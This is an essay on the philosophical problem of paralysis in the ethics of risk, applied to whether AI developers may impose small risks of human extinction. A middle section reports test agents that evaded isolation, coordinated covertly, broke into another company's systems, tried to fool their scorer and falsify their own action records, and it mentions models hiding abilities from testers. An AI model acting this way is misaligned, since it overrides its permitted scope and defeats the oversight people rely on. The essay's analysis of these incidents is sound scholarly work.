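# The problem of paralysis in the ethics of risk, and whether AI developers may impose small risks of catastrophe on everyone

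## Why a right against all risk would forbid almost everything

The ethics of risk is the part of moral philosophy concerned with when one person may expose another to a chance of harm. Its central difficulty is the problem of paralysis. If everyone has a right not to be exposed to any risk, then almost everything people do violates somebody's rights. Philosophers worked on the problem with traffic, pollution and household accidents in mind. It now also arises for companies that build advanced AI, because some of their own researchers think the technology could kill everyone.

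Two cases from the philosopher Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, bring the difficulty out. In one, a person A puts a bullet into one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and B never learns what happened. In the other, A drops a piece of bread into a toaster and presses the lever. There is some chance that this starts a fire which kills B next door. Smith puts it in the order of one in billions, without citing any fire statistics. (B might die in a fire whatever A does. The risk that A imposes is only that of B dying because A made toast.)

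Both acts are risk impositions because they expose another person to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. The Russian roulette is also a pure risk imposition, since no harm occurs and B feels no fear. Yet it seems to wrong B, and the toast doesn't. Smith gives reasons to think that the roulette is not only bad but also goes against a right of B's. No amount of pleasure, for A or anyone else, could justify it. B or a bystander may use even extreme force to stop A, and the state may punish A afterwards although nobody was hurt.

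That right would most naturally be a right against the risk itself, because A did not harm B and so did not violate the familiar right not to be harmed. The Risk Thesis is the claim that everyone has a right against being put at risk of harm, however small the risk.

### The argument step by step

Put the Risk Thesis first, and the argument is short:

1. Everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm.
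2. Virtually every act exposes someone to some risk of harm.
3. An act that infringes a right is impermissible.

So virtually every act is impermissible, toast included.

Nobody defends that conclusion. The argument is a reductio. Since the conclusion is absurd, at least one of the steps must be false, and the task is to find out which and what should replace it.

The case for a right against risk rests largely on examples like the revolver, which may have another explanation. Some philosophers hold that exposure to risk is itself a kind of harm. Claire Finkelstein argues that it lowers a person's welfare, and John Oberdiek argues that it reduces a person's autonomy by narrowing their options. Stephen Perry denies that risk is itself a harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, illustrates Perry's reasoning with a toxin in workplace air that gives roughly 25% of the exposed men a severe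 respiratory disease. In a deterministic world, each man either has the traits that let the toxin act or lacks them. The 25% describes the group and our ignorance about its members, so the risk itself does not make any one man worse off. Perry still thinks that imposing risk can infringe rights, because people have a second-order interest in the safety of the things they care about most.

This dispute matters less for paralysis than one might expect. If exposure to risk is a harm, then A harms the neighbours very slightly by making toast, and a right against harm forbids it just as a right against risk would. Smith grants that this view would change how we state the puzzles but sees no immediate solution in it. McKerlie (1986) makes a related point in *Rights and Risk*. We can say that an act that risks breaking someone's arm goes against their right not to have it broken, or we can posit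 a separate right against the risk, but either way we have to say how risky the act must be before the right forbids it.

Virtually every act carries some risk for others. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out that driving a car through a town raises everyone's chance of being run over and killed, and that heating a house with coal adds to the health risks of people who breathe the air. He writes that a right strict enough to rule out all such acts "would make human society impossible". Steigleder, who wants to base an ethics of risk on rights, concedes that an unqualified right against risk would drastically restrict freedom of action.

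To infringe a right is to act against it, and to violate it is to do so without sufficient justification. The argument assumes that rights are absolute, so that every infringement is a violation. Many philosophers reject this assumption, but rejecting it is not enough to show that making toast is permissible. Smith observes that a much weaker principle, that nobody may infringe a right merely for pleasure, leads to nearly the same conclusion. Someone who holds this principle can still allow infringements in emergencies, but the only reason to make most toast is that somebody would enjoy it, and the same is true of much of what people do in a day. A defender of the Risk Thesis therefore has to accept that quite trivial reasons can justify infringing a right.

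### How the problem got its name

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a probability of harm violates someone's rights, if the harm itself would violate them. The question was especially pressing for Nozick because he treated rights as nearly absolute and, as Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* summarises his position, took a right against a risk to be as strong as the right against the harm itself. Together, these assumptions leave no room for a weak right that a tiny risk could permissibly infringe. Nozick considered letting people take risks and compensate for any rights violations that result, and also considered banning risky acts outright, but neither option was entirely satisfactory.

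Peter Railton, writing in the 1980s, took paralysis to count against such a right. McKerlie thought that Nozick's own argument could be answered, but offered a different argument, about how risks spread across many people, and concluded that a view based on rights "cannot handle risk in a satisfactory way". Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1990 that escaping paralysis would require a threshold between risks that violate rights and risks that don't, that any such threshold would be vague, and that rights against risk would multiply uncontrollably. The problem's name comes from Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, whose survey of the literature appeared online in 2011 and in print in 2012. They observe that virtually all activity imposes some risk on others, and conclude that individual rights against exposure to risk are not practically possible.

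*The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) presents a different argument, despite the similar name. It combines ordinary moral constraints on doing harm with the large, unforeseeable long-run effects of everyday acts, and derives the absurd result that people should try to do as little as possible. The problem of paralysis instead arises from a right against risk, which that argument doesn't need, and would arise even if no act had any effect beyond next week.

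### Why not weigh total benefits against total costs?

One might instead give up rights against risk and permit a risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* gives the example of driving, which is unacceptable with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but acceptable with a 1 in 1 billion chance, if anyone is to drive at all. Comparing totals easily separates everyday cases like these without any special rule about rights.

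Hayenhjelm and Wolff reject this solution because it ignores who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. Hansson gives the example of a polluting industry in Sweden whose total economic advantages to the population outweigh the damage to health. The people who live next to the plant suffer all of that damage but receive a much smaller share of the advantages. A method that compares only totals cannot count this as an objection. It would also permit A to pull the trigger in the revolver example if enough spectators enjoyed the game.

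Another of Hansson's examples is less one-sided. Gas is leaking in the machine-room of a chemical factory, and only one repairman can stop it. If he is sent in, he has a 0.9 chance of dying in an explosion. Otherwise the gas must be released, which exposes each of 10,000 people nearby to a 0.001 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if he doesn't. Hansson claims only that a rational person may refuse to send him, on the ground that it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. Ten expected deaths is a lot to accept for that reason, and many people would send him. But they can still think that he has a complaint which the people who sent him need to answer.

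Weighing risks by probability is also harder to justify for rare disasters, because part of its appeal is that chance evens out over many decisions. If compulsory safety belts mean an expected 300 road deaths a year in some region instead of 400, then about 100 fewer people really will die each year. Hansson notes that this reasoning gives no support in a one-off case, and that nothing could level out an event like a nuclear war. Hansson was not writing about AI, but the same point applies to human extinction, which could happen only once.

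Proposals for AI developers still often call for such weighing. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders says developers should impose significant risks on others only with "overwhelming evidence of net benefit". That is a demanding standard of proof, and Saunders adds that people without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision. As worded, though, the rule requires a net benefit without specifying who must receive it.

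*Risk Ethics* contrasts a collectivist principle, under which a greater benefit to anybody can justify exposing a person to a risk, with an individualist one, under which only a greater benefit to the exposed person can. The individualist principle protects the neighbours of the factory, but it would also lead to paralysis, because a handful of people could block nearly any project.

Whether B may fight back, or claim compensation afterwards, also depends on whether A acted against a right of B's. Stockholm University stresses that we can't infer this from the permissibility of A's act, since an act may be permissible because it infringes no right or despite infringing one.

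### Where the ways out begin

One way to stop the argument is to narrow the right so that it covers the risk from the revolver but not the risk from the toaster. The right could apply only above a threshold of probability, or it could depend, as Smith proposes, on how much special explanation the harm would need if it occurred. Others keep the right against every risk but deny that infringing it is always wrong. Hansson, for example, treats it as a prima facie right, which holds unless a strong enough reason overrides it.

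Another approach appeals to the consent of the people at risk. Someone who freely agrees to a risk waives the right against it, and so has no complaint about being exposed to it. Since no driver can get the consent of everyone in a town, contractualists ask instead whether one could justify the principle behind an act to each person it affects. Much recent philosophical work on risk takes this contractualist approach, and it often sets aside the question of rights.

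### The risk from AI, and who calls it small

Most of this literature does not address AI. Whether a company may gamble with everyone's life became a public question in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

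Others have given similar figures. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. These figures are personal judgements, because there is nothing here to count like the chambers of a revolver. The more than 100 million views of Coxon's post don't settle the question either, since, as Lichtenberg notes, true and false warnings can spread in the same way.

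If Hubinger is right, however, the risk is not small. One bullet in a revolver with ten chambers gives a 10% chance of death, so the developers' conduct would be far closer to Smith's roulette than to the toast.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on language models (programs that repeatedly prompt such a model for the next action and then carry it out) can "on their own" become superintelligent and threaten human existence. He thinks the models' abilities are too uneven and limited. His judgement covers only one design, and models' abilities have been changing quickly. He still regards agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks, as hazardous already, and wants the companies to stop racing to make them more powerful.

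People dispute the phrase "a small risk of killing everyone" because Hubinger's figure is too high to call small, while Newport sees no route from these agents to extinction. Under the Risk Thesis this disagreement is irrelevant, because even a chance of one in billions would infringe the rights of every person alive. The number matters a good deal for anyone who wants a more usable principle, at least if that principle depends on how probable the harm is.

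Everyone imposes risks on other people, including drivers and anyone who cooks breakfast. If exposing others to danger were wrong in itself, nobody could permissibly leave the house. This is the problem of paralysis, and AI developers accused of endangering everyone may be tempted to argue from it that singling them out is arbitrary. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, instead explained the companies' decision to keep building by citing commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors, speaking in a personal capacity, as Nolan reports.

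In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a case that shows how little follows from the fact that everyday activities impose some risk. A taxi carrying you and your two closest relatives comes to a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver could not justify the jump by pointing out that he had been exposing the family to some risk ever since he picked them up, even though that is true.

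The absurdity of paralysis is good reason to think that people may impose some risks on one another, but it doesn't show which ones. The reply that "everyone imposes risks" therefore answers only critics who think imposing any risk is wrong, and neither Häggström's passengers nor the philosophers who worked on the problem think that.

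## Limiting the right to large or abnormal risks

One obvious fix is to limit the right to large risks. According to the High Risk Thesis, everyone has a right that others not expose them to a chance of harm above some threshold. For the sake of argument, Smith sets the threshold at 1 in 500,000. Making toast then infringes nobody's rights, because the chance of harm is one in billions. Ordinary Russian roulette still infringes B's rights, since it carries a 1 in 6 chance.

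An AI developer who accepts Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% can't use this defence, since no plausible threshold is that high. The defence could help only a developer whose risk really was small, and even that developer would have to answer two well-known counterexamples.

### Many revolvers, and poison in a river

Suppose that A has 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. A picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeping B and pulls the trigger. The bullet could be in any of 600,000 chambers, so B's chance of death is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. Smith thinks this is still the same kind of wrong as ordinary Russian roulette, for the same reasons. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because A can add revolvers until the risk is smaller than the risk from making toast.

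Nozick suggested that roulette differs from driving or mining because it has no value for society and is not a normal or important part of people's lives. This distinction would favor AI developers, because many people value their products. But Smith points out that making toast would not be as bad as roulette even if hardly anyone owned a toaster. Roulette also would not become acceptable if a society made it a cherished tradition, as the villagers do with a deadly lottery in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*.

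The other counterexample comes from the philosopher David McCarthy. A wants to get rid of a toxic chemical and can secretly dump it in a pond shared with B, which gives B a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. Or A can dump it in a river, which gives each of a million people downstream a 1 in a million chance. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person downstream is harmed is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Yet only the risk to B is above the threshold. Under the High Risk Thesis, using the pond therefore infringes one right and using the river infringes none, although using the river is about 630 times as likely to harm somebody. McCarthy responded by returning to the original Risk Thesis.

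### When everyone shares one risk

Neither Smith nor McCarthy applies these cases to AI. The river case is a poor model for extinction. Its small risks are independent, so they add up to a large chance of harming someone. With extinction, either everyone dies or no one does, so if each person's risk is 1 in a million, the chance that anyone dies is also 1 in a million.

That risk is below the 1 in 500,000 threshold, but imposed on all 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. This total makes no difference under the High Risk Thesis, because the threshold applies to each person's chance of harm separately.

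The threshold could instead fall as the harm grows, so that we may expose a stranger to a higher chance of a bruise than of death. Shelly Kagan argued in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) that only such a sliding threshold lets a defender of rights escape paralysis. He did not think the threshold had to fall in exact proportion to the harm, so two acts with the same expected harm may have different thresholds.

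How much risk a sliding threshold would let an AI developer impose depends almost entirely on how quickly the permitted probability falls as the number of deaths rises. If it falls in proportion to the number of deaths, and the limit for one death is 1 in 500,000, then the limit for 8 billion deaths is 1 in 4 quadrillion. It is hard to imagine a developer meeting that limit. It is still probably loose enough for everyday life, because ordinary acts presumably carry much less risk. If 8 billion people each did a hundred things a day, each with an extinction risk right at the limit, we should expect an extinction about every 14 years.

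But it isn't clear that someone who starts from individual rights can use this version. B's right protects B from being killed, and B loses one life whether or not everyone else dies too. Extinction also kills B's family and ends whatever B hoped would continue, so perhaps B has a stronger claim against it than against dying alone. That might justify a threshold several times lower, or even a hundred times lower, but hardly 8 billion times lower. To get that factor we have to add up everyone's deaths, and then the threshold is no longer based on what any one person can claim.

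### Häggström and the Faust parameter

Häggström does not rely on a theory of rights. If the taxi driver proposed a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing everyone in the car, he would not object, because crossing a street is far more dangerous. Nor would he object to an AI model with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, because even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

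If the risk is 1 in a million, Häggström gives the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight but won't call the risk impermissible on that basis alone. He hesitates because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms is a general problem, as in Pascal's Wager. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If we count them, a 1 in a million risk means 10 billion expected deaths. On Bostrom's larger estimates, which assume that humanity settles other galaxies or that minds can run on computers, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk means trillions of expected deaths. Someone who took those figures literally could not cross the street, so expected value reasoning can also lead to paralysis, even without any appeal to rights.

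This worry is much weaker at the probabilities people actually give for an AI catastrophe. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why mathematicians might work on AI safety. He notes that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. People plan for risks of one in a thousand and smaller in ordinary life.

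Häggström calls the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe the "Faust parameter", a term he takes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and reports Aaronson's own as 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson would not halt AI development if the risk of extinction were lower than that, partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Aaronson defined the parameter more narrowly in *Should GPT exist?*, as the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said that his "might be as high as 0.02". He wrote that he didn't know whether AI could help with humanity's other crises, but wanted to see it tried.

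The appeal to rescue can also be challenged. The post *Upper bounds on tolerable risk* denies that humanity faces a looming existential threat that only superintelligence could avert. If that is right, waiting for a safer method would mean going without the benefits of AI for some years, which is a real loss, but it would not leave humanity to be destroyed by something else.

Häggström places his own Faust parameter only within a wide range, far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also warns against applying such a number to one release at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably also acceptable for its successor and for every competitor's model. If these risks are independent, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% after ten and 49% after 35.

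Independence is a strong assumption. The models may all share some dangerous flaw, or none of them may have it. In that case, each uneventful release is slight evidence of safety, and the total risk grows more slowly. But later models are more capable, so a clean record with weaker ones may be weak evidence that they are safe. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper on using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, includes a similar calculation where the probability of keeping control falls exponentially over time. The total risk then depends on how often developers take the risk and how large it is each time.

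The High Risk Thesis has the same weakness, because its threshold applies to single acts. Two releases that each carry a 1 in 600,000 risk together carry a risk above 1 in 500,000. A company could avoid violating anyone's rights by dividing its work into smaller steps, unless we treat the whole programme as one act. Smith acknowledges that it matters how much we include in the description of an act, but leaves the question open for harder cases.

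### Numerical limits in other industries and in AI

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

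Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has extended this kind of reasoning to extinction. In an interview in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year and concludes that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

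Russell adds that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000. That is oddly low, given that the same interview attributes estimates of 10% and 25% to the chief executives of Google and Anthropic. If the figures cover the same period, a 10% risk would make the systems at least ten million times too dangerous. Russell bases the limit on an analogy with nuclear power, but doesn't explain why extinction should be only ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown.

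AI companies mostly don't state a probability. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (at hacking, for instance) at which a model needs extra safeguards. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), the companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The company promises to bring risks to an "acceptable" level but doesn't define that level, and it has no criteria for the risk that a model is misaligned. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* describes limits on the risk itself as more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to evaluate.

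Many developers also rely on marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to some baseline. This has some merit, because the right against risk concerns only the risk that A imposes. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers choose different baselines. If each of ten companies takes the other nine as its baseline, each can report that it adds very little risk, however dangerous the ten are together. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone.

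### Who has to know the number

Häggström cites the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, as a precedent for risking everyone's lives. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The consensus was that it probably wouldn't, and three of them looked into the question more closely. In their report, dated 1946, they found ignition very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström objects that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that. He sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, published with the model's release, in which the company judged the model "probably" not yet able to replicate on its own and called for more research.

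Accounts differ on the estimated odds of catastrophe at the Trinity test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* repeats a story, which it calls apocryphal, that the physicist Arthur Compton and colleagues put them below 3 in 100,000. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that Compton, in a 1959 interview, recalled odds of slightly less than one in three million. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites one account that Enrico Fermi thought the probability was as high as 10%. If the threshold were 1 in 500,000, the test would be permissible on the figure Compton recalled but would infringe the rights of everyone alive on Fermi's.

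The philosopher Susanne Burri, in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* (2022), argues that this kind of trouble is normal. She imagines a dog owner who wants to know how risky it is to walk a Pit Bull. National statistics might give one serious accident per million hours of dog-walking, but this breed has a dangerous reputation, and the owner lives in a crowded city, is experienced, and nearly always uses a leash. No data show how much each factor matters. The owner can keep researching indefinitely, guess at the adjustments, or settle for an average that doesn't describe this dog. Burri concludes that a principle based on the size of the individual risk often gives no useful guidance. Even an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would often decline to name a number. Under that principle, it would then often be indeterminate whether walking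 the dog is permissible, which is hard to believe.

Burri allows an exception where the evidence supports an upper limit on the risk. For example, an experienced owner who walks a friendly Labrador on a leash in the countryside can be confident that the risk is lower than average without knowing by how much. In other cases, she suggests relying on rules of due care, such as leash laws, that are based on data about society as a whole, while allowing justified departures from them.

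AI developers can't easily take either route. There are no statistics from which to estimate the risk that releasing a model causes extinction, and no long record of practice from which anyone could have worked out the equivalent of a leash law. Häggström, who does not discuss Burri, puts the burden on developers to demonstrate convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. That would be an upper limit of the kind Burri accepts, and ignorance would then count against taking the risk. An ordinary dog owner could never meet this demand, but the stricter standard can be defended for AI developers because the risk they impose falls on everyone on Earth.

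Häggström thinks the companies' current safety tests can't meet it either. No finite set of tests covers all the situations a model will encounter, and a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be able to hide its abilities from the testers. Testing can also be hazardous, because the company has to run the model to test it. In July 2026, a little under a year after he wrote this, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

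### Roulette, toast and special explanations

Smith's solution keeps the threshold but measures a risk by how much explanation the harm would need, instead of by its probability. If the revolver kills B, we don't need any special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and that one was no stranger than any other. We would need an explanation if A's toaster killed B. There must have been a fault in the wiring, something flammable nearby, and some reason why A neither put the fire out nor raised the alarm.

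Normic risk depends on this need for explanation. Smith ranks possible situations by how normal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the number of ranks between the most normal situations in which A does the act and the most normal ones in which the act leads to harm. A low number means a high risk. B's death by roulette has an abnormality of zero, however many revolvers there are, while death by toaster has a high abnormality. An improbable situation can still be normal. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but it needs no more explanation than any other.

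On the Normic High Risk Thesis, people have a right against harms whose abnormality would fall below some threshold. Roulette therefore infringes B's right, but toast doesn't. Smith tentatively suggests that this kind of risk matters morally because A is not fully responsible for harm that could occur only through some independent interfering factor, such as a gas leak.

The river case changes too. Whenever someone downstream is harmed, a particular person is harmed. So if harm to somebody would be fairly normal, harm to at least one particular person would be equally normal, and a high risk to the group can't consist only of low risks to its members. If exposure simply varies and the upper end of the range is poisonous, dumping the chemical in the river infringes a million people's rights.

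Smith admits that fences and penalties for trespassing could reverse this result. Anyone who fell ill would then have had to climb a fence, which calls for explanation, so the river might infringe nobody's rights even with a 63% chance that somebody gets hurt. Many people will find that hard to accept. Smith replies that we could demand a higher degree of abnormality, but if we demand too much, everyday acts infringe rights again and paralysis returns. Those who think the river is always worse could appeal to expected utility instead, but with enough revolvers, roulette would then count as better than making toast. Smith adds that we could accept both theses, so that a risk infringes a right if it is high in either sense.

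### Would an AI catastrophe need special explanation?

Smith does not discuss AI. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the best evidence for testing his account on it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) describes how it happened. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they detected one another through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them used it as a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, with some small successes.

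The faulty tasks, the shared software and the very persistent agents were all part of what OpenAI had set up, unlike a gas leak next door. Redwood Research notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so it is hard to attribute what happened in July to a single freak fault. Suppose that a company builds superintelligence after one of its senior researchers has said that the company has no plan for aligning it, and the system kills everyone. It would be odd to ask how this could have happened. On this view the act is Russian roulette, and it would still be roulette if the probability of catastrophe were lowered by adding more revolvers.

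On the other side, cheating on a test is very different from killing 8 billion people. If agents killed everyone, we would want to know how they got the means, why they wanted to, and why nobody managed to shut them down. These questions are much like those about the fire. One investigator's personal account of the incident is titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and normal outcomes don't usually surprise people. Developers are also adding safeguards. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

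The safeguards on AI agents are less reassuring than the fences along Smith's river. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. It would not be surprising if a system far more capable than the people guarding it got past them.

Much therefore depends on which act we are judging. If a company released one more model like today's and everyone died, the catastrophe would need a great deal of explanation. It would need little if the company had built superintelligence with no method for controlling it, so that act looks closer to playing roulette than to making toast. It also differs from the Trinity test, where igniting the atmosphere would have meant that the physicists' calculations were wrong, because no comparable calculation shows that superintelligence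 would be safe.

Deliberate misuse is harder to classify. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists it and loss of control as the two main routes to catastrophe, and Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI wiping out humanity. A terrorist's decision to build a weapon is an additional factor that might reduce the developer's responsibility, like the trespasser's decision to climb the fence. But the trespasser is the one who gets hurt, whereas a terrorist's victims would have done nothing to bring the harm on themselves.

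If we accept both of Smith's theses, a developer who believes the risk is 10% infringes everyone's rights, however abnormal the catastrophe would be. The normic test matters for a developer who has reduced the probability to, say, one in a billion. If the probability is low only because few of the many possible outcomes are fatal, the developer still infringes everyone's rights. To avoid this, it would need safeguards good enough that everyone could die only if something went wrong that called for an explanation.

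## Outweighing the right: good reasons, compensation and fair exchange

McCarthy, who returned to the Risk Thesis after rejecting thresholds, tries to escape paralysis by denying that infringing a right is always wrong. In the main example in McCarthy's *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), A suddenly needs a small dose of a drug to survive, and B, who is away on holiday, has plenty of it at home. Clearly, A may take the dose, although it belongs to B.

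Someone who believes rights are absolute could reply that B's right never covered emergencies. But A owes B compensation afterwards, and would owe nothing if the drug had been A's own. McCarthy, following Thomson, explains this debt by saying that A infringed B's right, but permissibly.

On this view, A may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds it. A may not take the drug if A would get only a little pleasure from it, or if B needs it to survive. McCarthy doesn't settle how much greater than the burden the good must be, but thinks it must probably be much greater. Some burdens may be so heavy that no amount of good could justify them.

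To apply this rule to risk, McCarthy multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm, or the certainty of a one-unit harm. A very small good is then enough to justify most everyday risks. Speeding requires a greater good, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation normally can't be justified.

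### Is a wish for toast enough?

If a wish for toast can justify infringing a neighbour's right, the infringement must be even more trivial than the wish. Smith finds it jarring that a right could count for so little, a problem philosophers call the "cheapening of rights".

McCarthy suspects that the discomfort is left over from the belief that rights are absolute. People may also take small risks too lightly, particularly risks they impose on very large numbers of others. A philosopher can also accept the Risk Thesis without recommending that neighbours accuse one another of infringing rights whenever they cook.

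That answers the worry that people would lose respect for rights, but not Smith's complaint that a right makes little difference if the benefit of making toast can outweigh it. McCarthy can reply that the right matters more in other cases. In the river case, a million small infringements may add up to a strong objection, although McCarthy admits that it is unclear how rights add up.

Roulette is a harder case. Suppose that A's drive in the country exposes Jones, who lives near the road, to a one in a million risk of death. A would get the same pleasure from playing roulette on Jones with one bullet in a million chambers. Jones's risk and A's pleasure are the same in both cases, yet only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that the roulette player intends to impose the risk, while the driver merely foresees it.

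This would help AI developers, who don't intend to endanger anyone. But Smith has a good counterexample. A's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make toast for A if A plays low-risk roulette on B. A wants only the toast, but accepting the offer is hardly better than playing for the thrill, because being willing to impose the risk for a trivial reward is nearly as bad as wanting to impose it.

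McCarthy does not discuss AI. If a developer imposes a one in a billion risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is eight, and the benefits of one good medicine could outweigh that. If Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is right, the burden on each person is at least a tenth of the burden of dying, which looks more like the radiation case. The rule gives little guidance between these extremes, because so much depends on what counts as "sufficiently".

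Thomson's version may require that at least one person gain more than the right-holder loses. A developer could meet this requirement even at a 10% risk, because a patient whose life AI saves gains a whole life, while each other person bears only a tenth of the burden of losing one. Neither version requires that the people at risk gain anything.

### Paying for the risk or paying for the harm

If infringing a right means owing compensation, A seems to owe the neighbours something each time A makes toast. McCarthy compares two ways of paying. Under the Direct Payment Rule, A pays B for bearing the risk, whether or not harm follows. For someone who is neutral about financial risk, ten dollars makes up for a one in ten chance of losing a hundred. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, A pays only if B is harmed, and then compensates B in full. McCarthy argues that this guarantee fully compensates B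 for the risk, because B ends up no worse off either way.

The Natural Lottery Rule is much easier to follow than direct payment. With a one in ten thousand risk, direct payment would require ten thousand times as many payments in the long run. A would also have to identify everyone at risk and know the probability, whereas the guarantee covers the harm however likely it was. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with negligence law, but Handfield and Pisciotta argue in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* that these objections fail against McCarthy's theory.

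The philosopher Sune Holm argued in 2016 that McCarthy's proposal brings back the problem of paralysis, though he allowed that some other account of compensation might avoid it. The guarantee has its full value only if A is certain to honour it. Few drivers could pay for a serious injury without insurance, and nobody can compensate the dead, a limit that Holm notes but sets aside. If people were allowed to drive only when they could compensate for any harm that might result, nobody would be allowed to drive. McCarthy can reply that whether a risk is permissible depends on weighing the good against the burden, and that compensation is owed separately. But then the promise to compensate does not help to justify a risk of death.

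Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, rejects Nozick's idea of taking risks and compensating any victims, even where money can make up for the harm. A bully who keeps violating someone's rights and pays in full each time is only paying a price for doing it. To right a wrong, compensation must express regret and an intention not to repeat the wrong, and nobody can sincerely offer that for a risk they are about to take. Hayenhjelm still thinks payment can help share burdens fairly, for example with people who live next to a nuclear plant that everyone has agreed to build.

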